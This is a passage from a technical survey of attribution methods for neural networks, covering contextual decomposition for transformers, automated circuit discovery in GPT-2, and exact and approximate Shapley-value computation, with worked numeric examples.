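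$$\beta^{\text{score}}_i = \frac{\beta^q \cdot \beta^k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \beta^a = \text{softmax}(\beta^{\text{score}}), \qquad \beta^z = \sum_i \beta^a_i\,\beta^v_i.$$

At each step the remainder is the full quantity minus the relevant part. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask removes later positions before the softmax. A final weighted sum turns $z$ into the head's output, again with a shared intercept.

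Suppose a head looks at two positions and its queries, keys and values are single numbers:

| Quantity | Relevant part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 1 |
| First key | 1 | 0 |
| Second key | 0 | 0 |
| First value | 2 | 1 |
| Second value | 0 | 2 |

The full scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.881 and 0.119 and the output is 0.881 × 3 + 0.119 × 2 = 2.881. The relevant parts alone give scores of 1 and 0 and weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so the group gets 0.731 × 2 = 1.462. Two other rules are possible. We can keep the head's actual weights and divide only the values, or we can treat the whole head as one two-player game:

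| Rule | Group | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 1.462 | 1.419 |
| Actual attention weights | 1.762 | 1.119 |
| Shapley value for the head | 1.421 | 1.459 |

All three divisions add up to 2.881.

The rules differ more fundamentally when a group only changes where the head attends. If the query is still 1 + 1, but the keys of 1 and 0 and the values of 3 and 1 come entirely from the remainder, the output is 2.762. Without the group's half of the query, attention would be more even and the output would be 2.462. The Shapley value assigns the group half of this difference, or 0.150. CD-T and the actual-weights rule both assign it 0 because none of the values came from the group.

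### From groups of inputs to attention heads

In earlier work, the relevant part started as the vectors of the chosen words. Hsu and colleagues point out that the rules do not depend on where the division starts, so we can split any activation inside the network and follow its parts to any later activation. For an attention head $s$ with output $a_s(x)$ on input $x$, they set

$$\beta_s = a_s(x) - \mu_s, \qquad \gamma_s = \mu_s,$$

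where $\mu_s$ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs. The relevant part is then what the head does differently on this input. Scoring its effect on a later head, or on a logit, takes at most about as much computation as one run of the model.

Hsu and colleagues give no rule for dividing the activation function in the MLPs that lie between the attention heads. They say that self-attention was the only part of a transformer without a rule and refer readers to the papers by Murdoch and colleagues and Singh and colleagues. Those papers cover tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU, but GPT-2, the language model in two of Hsu and colleagues' three experiments, uses GELU. Their general principle is to put every term that depends only on $\beta$ in the relevant part, which would suggest GELU($\beta$), but they do not confirm this.

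The choice of rule matters when the starting point is a deviation from an average. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 5 from the average and −2 from a head's deviation, so the head lowers the unit's output from 5 to 3. The group-alone rule assigns ReLU(−2) = 0 to the deviation and 3 to the remainder, so the head appears to have had no effect. The Shapley rule assigns −1 to the deviation. GELU behaves similarly here, since GELU(−2) is about −0.05.

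### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out a particular task. The standard way to find one is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input and records how the model's output changes. Hsu and colleagues instead use CD-T scores to search backwards from the output:

1. Score every head by its contribution to the model's output on the task.
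2. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit.
3. Remove any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance.
4. Make the heads just found the new targets, score every earlier head by its contribution to them, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the circuit performs about as well as the whole model or no longer improves.

When the target is another head, there is no task score to compute, so Hsu and colleagues use the size of the relevant part relative to the remainder. For a set of targets $T$, the relevance of head $s$ is

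$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert\beta_t\rVert_1}{\lVert\gamma_t\rVert_1},$$

where the double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. They divide these scores by the average for each layer, because scores from different layers tend to differ in scale. They can also score a head's output at one position in the text separately from its output at other positions.

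### Results on three tasks

Hsu and colleagues tested the search on tasks for which other researchers had found circuits by hand. In the first, GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the second, it has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the third, a four-layer transformer without MLPs has to predict the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

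Hsu and colleagues ranked the heads by varying how many to keep, then compared the ranking with the circuits found by hand. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a random head from the circuit ranks above a random head from outside it. CD-T averaged 97%, compared with 50% for guessing. ACDC, an automated form of activation patching, was no more accurate on any task and took hours where CD-T took seconds.

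CD-T is faster only than ACDC. Syed, Rager and Conmy had already replaced patching with a linear approximation in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Their method needs two forward passes and one backward pass. It ran about as fast as CD-T and matched the circuits found by hand slightly less well on the first two tasks.

In the first task, CD-T readily found the heads that copy the correct name, as well as heads that work against the correct answer, which other methods tend to miss. It then found the heads that feed into the copying heads, though its results differed from the earlier hand analysis in a few places further back. For this demonstration, Hsu and colleagues partly followed that analysis when choosing which positions to search, so the match is less independent than the ROC AUC figures.

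Circuits found by hand may be wrong or incomplete, so Hsu and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit preserves when the outputs of all other heads are set to their averages. CD-T reached full faithfulness with fewer heads than the linear approximation on all three tasks, but the circuits found by hand were still more faithful than automatically found ones of the same size. The researchers also tested whether each circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, which is what they mean by "80% more faithful." The CD-T circuits passed even when the random ones contained up to about 60% of the model.

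Faithfulness averages a task score over many inputs and can hide errors on individual ones. In the Python task, a CD-T circuit kept 3.235 logits of the full model's 3.661-logit advantage for the correct name over the best alternative. Yet the circuit ranked the correct name first in only 57% of cases, while the full model did so in all of them.

Hsu and colleagues list several limits. They tested few models and datasets, built circuits only from attention heads, and left all the MLPs in place. The relevance score ignores sign, so a head that harms performance can rank as high as one that helps. Some settings, such as the number of heads to keep at each step, still must be tuned by hand.

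They also say that CD-T needs no manually crafted examples, but the averages in their experiments came from specially altered inputs, such as sentences with random names. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) removes the need for such inputs and uses the resulting circuits to adapt models to languages with little training data.

### What "no approximations" means

Hsu and colleagues contrast CD-T with linear approximations to patching and say that its equations involve "no approximations". This is true of the sum of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which equals the actual activation at every step, up to rounding. But the actual-weights rule and the Shapley rule in the attention example also have exact sums, and they gave the group different shares of the same output.

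The linear method estimates the effect of patching, so we can measure its error by patching. CD-T's rules define its score without reference to any other quantity, so the score has an error only if we choose a target to compare it with. If we choose the effect of patching, CD-T is an approximation too. In the ReLU example, patching the head to its average changes the output by 2, but the group-alone rule gives the head a score of 0.

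To keep the calculation numerically stable, the published procedure of Hsu and colleagues finds entries where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have opposite signs, sets one of them to 0 and gives the other the sum. For example, parts of 3 and −2 become 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. The total remains exact, but the division becomes even less informative because it no longer shows that the two contributions opposed each other.

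The main evidence for CD-T is therefore how closely its results match circuits that researchers found by hand. This match supports using the scores to rank heads, which only requires that important heads score higher than unimportant ones. It gives much less support to reading a single score as the amount a head contributed.

### Fixing the attention weights

Other methods for transformers divide the values and hold the attention weights fixed. *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also holds fixed the standard deviation in layer normalisation and whether each ReLU is on or off. Every activation is then a weighted sum of the input vectors and the intercepts, so it can be divided like the output of a linear model. For ReLU, this is the proportional rule.

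The main gain is consistency. A phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, and one pass can score every word. Yang and colleagues show that dividing an intercept's effect according to the absolute size of each contribution, as Singh and colleagues do, breaks this consistency, and that only dividing it in proportion to the signed contributions preserves it. Signed shares become very large when the contributions almost cancel, so Yang and colleagues switch to absolute values in those cases.

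They tested the scores by deleting the 20% of tokens that scored highest and measuring the fall in the predicted class's probability. On short film reviews, their method scored 57.7, against 53.3 for leave-one-out, 43.6 for integrated gradients, 8.9 for the rules of Singh and colleagues and 5.7 for random deletion. Its lead over leave-one-out was larger on longer reviews, at 87.1 against 59.7, but in translation it was slightly behind, at 68.0 against 68.8. The review results come from a modified classifier. The original, a version of RoBERTa, uses GELU, which has no on or off state, so they replaced GELU with ReLU and retrained the model on the task.

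To check whether fixing the weights loses much, Yang and colleagues compared the gradient that reaches the input through the attention scores and standard deviations with the gradient through the values. The first was less than a ten-thousandth the size of the second in the short reviews and about 15% of its size in translation. Gradients measure only the effects of small changes, but the difference between the tasks makes sense. A sentiment classifier can often pick up positive and negative words anywhere in the text, whereas a translation model must find the right source word at each step.

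*DePass* (2025) applies the same idea to newer language models. It splits each activation into parts that always add up to the whole, and these parts can start from any chosen components. It keeps the original attention weights, scales every part by the same normalising factor, and divides each MLP neuron's output among the parts.

Relevance propagation can reach the same division by working backwards. If we treat the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal, the signal-take-all rule from the LSTM work gives all the credit to the value, as if the weight were a constant. The equal split, which follows the Shapley value, also gives credit to whatever determined the attention weight, so it needs a further rule to pass that credit back through the softmax.

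### Attribution graphs

Even with fixed attention weights, the activation functions inside the MLPs are still hard to divide. A different approach replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* combines transcoders with sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small. The resulting graph is linear in the MLPs and in the part of attention that carries values between positions, so calculating one feature's effect on another requires no approximation.

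An attribution graph shows such effects for a single input. According to SourcePulse's *circuit-tracer by safety-research*, the open-source library circuit-tracer computes the direct effect of each input token and feature on later features and on the logits, then removes the weaker nodes. The graph includes error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

No Shapley rule is needed, because the remaining steps are linear once we know which features are active. However, the graph describes a replacement for the MLPs, and the explanation is incomplete if the error nodes carry much of the effect. Such a linear graph also shows what passed through an attention head but not why the head attended to those positions.

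### Shapley rules for internal units

Two recent methods apply a version of the Shapley value to internal units. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) starts from integrated gradients, which section two linked to the Aumann–Shapley value. Its method, CODEC, calculates how much each channel (the units that share one set of convolutional weights) contributes to the winning logit in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. Contributions can be positive or negative, so a strongly active channel can count against a class.

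CODEC then trains a sparse autoencoder on the contributions from 50,000 images to find channels that tend to act together. These combinations corresponded more closely to image classes than combinations found from activations alone, especially in the middle layers. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in the two best-matching combinations greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. This test intervenes on the network, so it does not depend on whether the division into contributions is correct. Integrated gradients are complete in principle, but Melander and colleagues use only ten steps along the path, so the sum is approximate.

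Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, use the ordinary Shapley value. The players are the model's units, so no activation has to be divided. They switch off many combinations of units and record the model's output each time. Their largest example is Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose layers each contain eight alternative MLPs, called experts. Its 256 experts can form $2^{256}$ coalitions, so a calculation on this scale can only use a sample of them.

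One expert in the first layer stood out in arithmetic, language identification and factual recall. Removing it cut average accuracy, initially 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer had little effect. Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to choose which experts to remove before a test on school mathematics problems. The full model got about 65% of the problems right. Accuracy fell by 14% without the 70 lowest-scoring experts and to zero without the 40 highest-scoring ones.

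These scores directly measure the effect of removing components, including any effect on which tokens later attention heads attend to. But they require many runs of the model, whereas CD-T tracks a component's contribution in about one. They also score each expert as a whole, so they show that an expert matters for arithmetic but not which words in a problem it responded to.

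## How far are layer-by-layer scores from the Shapley values of the whole network?

A group's Shapley value for the whole network is calculated by running the network on different coalitions of inputs. Layer-by-layer methods instead divide the output of one function at a time among the groups and pass the parts to the next function. Under certain conditions, the two scores are equal in a network with one hidden layer, but they can differ once a second hidden layer is added.

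### One hidden layer

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the activations in a single hidden layer:

$$F(x) = c + \sum_j u_j\, f\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}x_i\Big).$$

If absent inputs are zero and the intercepts are always present, the worth of a coalition $S$ is

$$v(S) = c + \sum_j u_j\, v_j(S), \qquad v_j(S) = f\Big(b_j + \sum_{i \in S} w_{ji}x_i\Big).$$

Each $v_j$ is the small game whose Shapley values divide unit $j$'s activation among the groups. Because Shapley values are additive, a group's Shapley value for the whole network is the weighted sum of its shares in the units, so the layer-by-layer score matches it exactly.

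This is a better argument for putting the intercept first than the improved results Murdoch and colleagues reported. In the earlier example of a tanh with an intercept of 1 and another term of 2, the intercept is always present, so the other term's network-level value is tanh(3) − tanh(1) = 0.233. Putting the intercept first gives the term this same value, while averaging over positions gives it 0.599.

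The group-alone rule that Singh and colleagues adopted for ReLU uses only half of the two-player Shapley formula, so its scores can differ from the Shapley values of the whole network even with one hidden layer.

### Two hidden layers

Now consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU units, one after the other:

$$F(a,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(a-b) - 1\big).$$

Let $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, with a baseline of zero for both. There are four coalitions:

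| Inputs present | First unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

Input $a$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes last, so its network-level value is 0.5. Input $b$ adds 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes last, so its value is −0.5.

We divide one layer at a time, starting with the first unit, whose terms are 2 and −1 and whose output is 1. The Shapley shares are 1.5 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$. The second unit receives these two parts and adds its intercept of −1. Every coalition includes the intercept, so the part from $a$ alone produces ReLU(1.5 − 1) = 0.5, and the other three coalitions produce 0. The final scores are 0.25 for $a$ and −0.25 for $b$, half of the whole network's Shapley values.

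The error arises when the first unit's scores are passed to the second unit. Calculating the effect of $a$ alone on the second unit requires the first unit's output with only $a$ present, which is 2. The layer-by-layer method instead uses 1.5, the average of what $a$ adds to the first unit with and without $b$. For $b$ alone, it uses −0.5 instead of 0, although a ReLU can never output a negative number. A nonlinear function of an average generally differs from the average of the function's values, so the second unit's scores are calculated from the wrong numbers even though the first unit's scores are exact. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) make the general point in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values.

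Layer-by-layer scores can change even when the function does not. If we remove the second intercept, the second ReLU has no effect, because the first unit's output is never negative. The network then computes ReLU($a − b$), and the Shapley values of the whole network are 1.5 and −0.5. But dividing the parts 1.5 and −0.5 again at the second ReLU gives 1.25 and −0.25. Each redundant ReLU halves the score of $b$, so a third would give 1.125 and −0.125.

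Ancona and colleagues list implementation invariance among the desirable properties of an attribution method, meaning that two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. Network-level Shapley values have this property because they depend only on the network's outputs. Layer-by-layer scores lack it, and they can also violate the null-player axiom. Suppose a network subtracts the output of the single ReLU from the output of the doubled one. The result is 0 for every input, yet the layer-by-layer scores are −0.25 for $a$ and 0.25 for $b$.

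For two groups, we could easily avoid the difference between layer-by-layer scores and the Shapley values of the whole network by carrying four numbers for each unit, one for each coalition, instead of two parts, and averaging only at the end. This is the same as running the network four times.

### The cost of exact values

Four runs take little compute, but the number of coalitions doubles with each additional group we score separately. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 players. They needed 262,144 evaluations per example to get exact values for a network with 18 inputs.

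For neural networks in general, there is probably no shortcut that avoids listing the coalitions. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such problem, which they regard as harder still.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for binarised networks, whose inputs are 1 or −1, even with a single hidden layer. In the proof, absent inputs take random values, so by completeness the Shapley values add up to the network's output minus its average output over all possible inputs. Anyone who could compute the Shapley values quickly could therefore compute that average quickly, and from it the number of inputs that the network accepts. A small network of this kind can represent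 a logical formula, so that the inputs it accepts are the formula's solutions, and counting those is known to be #P-hard.

Shapley values can be hard to compute even without random replacements. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) study the simpler case of one fixed baseline, as in the example above. They show that no algorithm can compute these values in polynomial time for sigmoid networks unless P = co-NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) For recurrent ReLU networks that give a yes-or-no answer, they show that even deciding whether an input's Shapley value is above a threshold is co-NP-hard.

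Their proof uses voting games like Serrano's parliament, but with any quota of votes in place of a simple majority. Null players are easy to spot in a small parliament, but with many parties of different sizes the problem is co-NP-complete. For any such game, Marzouk and colleagues construct a network that imitates it. A party can never make a winning coalition lose by joining it, so its Shapley value is positive exactly when it makes some losing coalition win. A fast method for computing the network's Shapley values would therefore also identify the null players. A sigmoid network only approximates a sharp quota, so the test uses a small positive threshold instead of zero.

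The same work gives polynomial-time algorithms for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, so the difficulty depends on the model. Additivity reduces the network's value to a sum over units, but this helps less than the one-layer result might suggest, because a single unit with many inputs and a sharp threshold is already one of these voting games.

These results concern the worst case. They do not rule out fast exact calculation for a particular network and input.

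### When every coalition stays in one linear region

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off. Each pattern of active and inactive units therefore defines a region of inputs in which the output is a weighted sum plus a constant. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, use this to write down an exact formula. If the inputs for all coalitions lie in the same region as the actual input, then the Shapley value of input $i$ is

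$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the network's weight for that input in the region and $x'_i$ is the baseline value. Finding $w_i$ takes only a multiplication of the weight matrices, with the inactive units left out.

The condition is very restrictive because it requires the network to be linear over the whole box whose corners are the coalitions. The regions are convex, so one that contains every mixture of actual and baseline values also contains everything between them. In the two-input example, the condition fails because the first unit is active with $a$ alone and inactive with $b$ alone. With an intercept of 3, that unit's sums for the four coalitions would be 3, 5, 2 and 4, so it would stay active for all of them.

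Villani and McBurney acknowledge that replacing a value will usually move the input to a different region. Their formula for that case uses the right linear model for each coalition, but it sums over all coalitions, so computing it still takes exponential time.

When the condition holds, we hardly need the Shapley value. Ancona and colleagues prove that leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. Applying the Shapley rule layer by layer is exact there too, as long as the intercepts are always present, because each part passes through every active unit unchanged. The methods give different scores only when units switch on or off between coalitions, and that is when users would most want to know which method to trust.

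### Bounding the exact value

A network that is not linear across all coalitions may still be linear across large sets of them. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact algorithm based on this idea, using existing techniques for proving that networks behave safely on whole ranges of inputs.

The algorithm starts with all the coalitions that a player could join and calculates a lower and an upper bound on what the player could add to any of them. To get these bounds, it passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. If a ReLU's argument lies between −1 and 2, for example, its output lies between 0 and 2. The algorithm then picks another player and splits the coalitions into those that include it and those that do not. A set of coalitions in which $s$ players are fixed, $r$ of them present, carries a share of the Shapley weight equal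 to

$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

The weighted sum of the sets' bounds gives bounds on the Shapley value. In the two-input example, $a$ adds between 0 and 1, so its Shapley value lies between 0 and 1. Splitting on $b$ gives two sets, each with weight one half. In one, $a$ adds exactly 1, and in the other exactly 0, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The algorithm can stop splitting a set once its two bounds are equal, however many coalitions the set contains.

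Boetius and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with an 8 × 8 grid of patches as players. There are $2^{64}$ coalitions, far too many to list, but the algorithm found the exact values for an image in 34 seconds because the output was constant over many of them. Digit images are mostly black, and replacing a black patch with zeros changes nothing, so this was probably a favourable case.

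On tabular data, the algorithm found exact values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions. The standard program, which lists every coalition, was faster on smaller problems but ran out of memory beyond $2^{20}$. On one dataset with $2^{60}$ coalitions, the algorithm took 13 seconds to find each value to within 10% of the network's output. On three others with fewer than 60 features, it could not find tight bounds. Running time also depended on the activation function. For networks trained to classify mushrooms, exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU and 670 seconds with tanh, which is never exactly linear.

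These are still small networks, so for larger ones the practical choice is between different approximations.

### Passing multipliers backwards

Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP as a "compositional approximation" of Shapley values. It calculates Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them backwards from the output. For each component, DeepLIFT's multiplier is an input's share of the change in output divided by the input's change from the baseline. Multiplying these multipliers along each path and summing over the paths gives the score of a network input.

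Exact Shapley values take little computation for some components. For the maximum of $M$ inputs, Lundberg and Lee reduce the computation from about $M2^M$ steps to about $M^2$ by sorting the inputs first. Singh and colleagues gave up the Shapley rule in a max-pooling layer, but with this method, computation time is not a compelling reason to do so.

Deep SHAP needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it still has the composition problem. In the two-input example, the second unit's only input is the first unit's activation, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the full input. The second unit outputs 0 in both cases, so the multiplier is 0, and $a$ and $b$ both get a score of 0 however we divide the first unit's activation between them. The backward method does worse here than passing the parts forward because it compares only the full input with the baseline.

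*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, by Chen, Lundberg and Lee, generalises Deep SHAP to G-DeepSHAP. One change is that G-DeepSHAP compares the input with many real inputs in turn and averages the scores, whereas Deep SHAP compares it with a single average input. The results differ for nonlinear functions. For example, suppose a ReLU has an input of 3 and the baselines are −2 and 2. The output changes by 3 from the first baseline and by 1 from the second, so the average change is 2. From the average baseline, which is 0, the output changes by 3. The correct Shapley value is 2 when an absent input takes its value from a randomly chosen baseline.

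G-DeepSHAP also allows the components to be different kinds of model. A bank might feed a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another into its own model. The bank divides its model's output between the two scores and sends each company its share to divide further. The companies have to agree on a set of baselines but don't have to show each other their models. The layer-by-layer approach therefore has an advantage beyond speed here, because running the whole chain on every coalition would require access to all three models.

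Chen and colleagues describe G-DeepSHAP as biased, meaning its error would remain even with unlimited computation. It is exact if every model in the chain is linear. It scores a group by adding the members' scores, which generally does not give the group's own Shapley value.

Ablation tests replace the highest-scoring inputs and record how the output changes. In these tests on a convolutional network that feeds a tree model, G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best sampling method and was at least ten times faster. The tests show whether a method ranks important inputs highly, but they do not measure how far its scores are from the exact Shapley values.

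### Following random coalitions

Ancona and colleagues developed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which keeps more information between layers. It uses the fact that an input's Shapley value is the average, over all coalition sizes, of the input's expected contribution to a random coalition of that size. DASP estimates the expected contribution for each size without drawing any coalitions.

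Suppose a unit in the first layer has $N$ terms with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If a random coalition of $k$ terms is present, the sum has mean $k\mu$ and variance

$$k\sigma^2\,\frac{N-k}{N-1}.$$

DASP treats this sum as normally distributed and passes its mean and variance through the network. Each operation has a formula that turns the mean and variance of its input into those of its output. To score an input, DASP does this calculation with and without that input and takes the difference between the mean outputs.

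Other layer-by-layer methods lose the variance of a unit's input across coalitions. For a ReLU unit with terms 4, −2, 1 and 1, the sum over all coalitions of two terms has a mean of 2 and a variance of 6, and the unit's average output is 2.33. Applying the ReLU to the mean alone gives 2. DASP's formula, which also uses the variance, gives 2.29.

With two players, an input can join only one coalition of each size, so the variance is zero and DASP is exact. The table compares several methods on the two-input example. The group-alone row shows the score of each input in turn, with the intercept fully present.

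| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Network-level Shapley value | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| DASP | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley rule, layer by layer | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Deep SHAP | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 |
| Group alone | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −1 |

With more players, DASP has its own errors because it assumes that the sums are normally distributed, which is only roughly true, and that the units in a layer are independent. In a real network, the activations of two units that respond to the same inputs rise and fall together as the coalition changes.

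Scoring $N$ inputs takes on the order of $N^2$ evaluations, or $KN$ if we use only $K$ of the possible coalition sizes. Each evaluation takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one because it tracks a variance as well as a mean for every unit.

Ancona and colleagues measured how far the scores from several methods were from the Shapley values of three networks. The first network predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs, and they calculated its exact values for 100 test cases. The second looks for short patterns in DNA sequences of 200 letters, and the third classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Exact calculation was impossible for these two, so they sampled until the estimates settled, which took six million evaluations and about four hours for 50 images of digits.

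In Ancona and colleagues' plots, DASP had a smaller error than integrated gradients, leave-one-out and both DeepLIFT rules, and its ranking of the inputs agreed better with the reference ranking. Sampling eventually did better than DASP but needed many more evaluations. On the digits, Ancona and colleagues describe the gap between DASP and the other biased methods as significant. In the DNA test, the best of the fast backward methods used DeepLIFT's proportional rule in the convolutional layers and its RevealCancel rule in the final hidden layer.

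*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) traces DeepLIFT's bias to both its local approximations and the chain rule, but notes that DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP support more types of layers than DASP. DASP needs a formula for the mean and variance of every operation's output. Ancona and colleagues gave such formulas for weighted sums, ReLU and max pooling, and left recurrent networks for later work.

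### Sampling and regression

Sampling methods treat the network as a black box, so they have no composition error. The simplest method averages contributions over a random sample of orders, as diagnnose can do for a single activation function. Its estimates have no systematic error, but they vary from run to run, and making them ten times more precise takes about a hundred times as many samples.

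KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, uses each sampled coalition to estimate all the Shapley values at once. It approximates the worth of a coalition by a constant plus one number for each player present. If we fit these numbers to all the coalitions with suitable weights, and require completeness, they are the Shapley values. KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting to a sample of coalitions. On the handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found KernelSHAP less accurate than simple sampling for the same number of evaluations. They suspect that its linear approximation suits complex models poorly.

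Recent work improves both the choice of coalitions and the function fitted to them. Leverage SHAP, by Musco and Witter, samples coalitions according to their influence on the regression. For $d$ players, a coalition $S$ has influence $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$, so the sampling amounts to picking a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. *PolySHAP* (2026) restates their guarantee that, for a fixed accuracy and probability of failure, the number of coalitions needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of players. *PolySHAP* also adds terms for combinations of players to the regression, so the fitted function can match the network more closely.

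*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a function whose Shapley values are easy to compute, such as an ensemble of decision trees, and uses sampling to correct for what that function misses. The correction keeps the estimates unbiased even if the fit is poor, but they vary more when the fit is worse.

Until recently, researchers could check such estimators only on small problems or on models like decision trees. Boetius and colleagues computed exact values for neural networks with more inputs and tested the estimators against them. Leverage SHAP had a lower mean squared error than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller problems. TreeMSR, the tree-based version of regression adjustment, was accurate on some datasets and inaccurate on others.

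A single run of an estimator was much faster than the exact algorithm, but it doesn't show how much the estimates might vary. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times on the mushroom network, at the largest sample size that fitted in memory, took 346 seconds, while the exact algorithm took 25 seconds. Even then, neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR was as accurate as the exact algorithm.

### Networks designed for exact values

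We can also choose the network's architecture so that Shapley values are easy to compute. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) introduces ShapNets, which are built from modules with only a few inputs each. The computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it stays small for each module, and the network produces its attributions in the same forward pass as its prediction. Since the attributions are available during training, developers can train the network to give them desired properties, such as being concentrated on a few inputs.

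*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* distinguishes shallow ShapNets, which have one hidden layer and give exact values, from deep ones, which combine the modules' values hierarchically and give approximations. The two-input network shows why depth matters. Each unit is small enough to divide exactly, but chaining the results gives only half the correct scores.

HarsanyiNet avoids this problem by giving each hidden unit a fixed set of inputs and making the unit output zero if any of them is absent. Each unit is then one of the simple games from the proof of Shapley's theorem, so its contribution to the output is divided equally among those inputs. For example, if a unit's inputs are the words "not" and "good" and it adds 2 to a logit when both are present, each word gets 1. Summing these shares over all units gives exact Shapley values in one forward pass, at any depth.

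Neither design can explain an existing network. Users have to train a new model within the restrictions, and the exact values describe that model.

### The gap for contextual decomposition

Ancona and colleagues did not include CD in their comparison, and Boetius and colleagues tested statistical estimators, so neither study measured CD's error. The results show that layer-by-layer methods such as DeepLIFT can be noticeably inaccurate, but CD passes parts forward under different rules, so DeepLIFT's error is a poor guide to CD's.

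The difference would be easy to measure, since computing the exact Shapley value for a phrase takes only four runs of the network, and a user could compare it with the CD score for thousands of phrases. The user would only have to choose what to put in place of the absent words.

The single LSTM step worked through earlier suggests what such a comparison might find. We can treat the whole step as one game, with the phrase's terms and the remainder's terms as the two players and the intercepts always present. The table compares the resulting Shapley values with CD's scores and with an intermediate version that applies the Shapley rule to every activation function and product in turn. All three versions keep the output gate at its actual value of 0.5, as Murdoch and colleagues do.

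| Method | Phrase | Remainder | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD, 2018 rules | 2.124 | −0.519 | (in remainder) |
| Shapley rule at every operation | 1.845 | −0.487 | 0.247 |
| Whole step as one game | 1.727 | −0.369 | 0.247 |

CD's score overestimates the phrase's Shapley value for this step by 23%. About 70% of the excess comes from CD's conventions for cross-terms and constants, and the rest comes from dividing each function's output in turn. Other numbers would give different proportions, and a real LSTM repeats the step at every word, so the errors could build up or partly cancel. But in this case, replacing the 2018 rule for products with the Shapley rule would remove more of the error than any improvement in how the parts pass from one function to the next.

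## What happens to the joint effects of several groups?

Shapley values depend on how the inputs are grouped into players. For the function $f = x_1x_2x_3$, with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 1 if all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so the input added last contributes the whole 1. Each input is last in a third of the orders and gets 1/3. If inputs 1 and 2 form a single player, there are only two orders, and the pair is last in one of them. The pair therefore gets 1/2, less than the total of 2/3 that the two inputs get as separate players.

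CD scores each group in a separate game with two players, the group and everything else. A Shapley value calculated this way gives input 1 a score of 1/2, because inputs 2 and 3 are merged into one player. Inputs 2 and 3 also get 1/2 each in their own games, so the three scores add up to 1.5 although the output is 1. CD's 2018 rule leaves cross-terms with other words out of a phrase's score, so it would give each input 0.

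Merging groups can also raise their combined share. In Serrano's parliament, the three largest parties get 1/3 each. If two of them merge, they win every vote, and their combined share rises from 2/3 to 1.

A group's share also depends on how the other inputs are grouped. In a product of four inputs, a group containing inputs 1 and 2 gets 1/2 of the joint effect if inputs 3 and 4 form a single group, but 1/3 if they are separate players.

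### Harsanyi dividends

The joint effect of two groups A and B is what they produce together beyond what each produces alone:

$$v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing).$$

In the two-player game from the first section, the joint effect is 7 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 2. In their paper on *shapiq*, a software library for such calculations, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) call a positive joint effect synergy and a negative one redundancy. Their example of synergy is latitude and longitude, which give an exact location only when combined.

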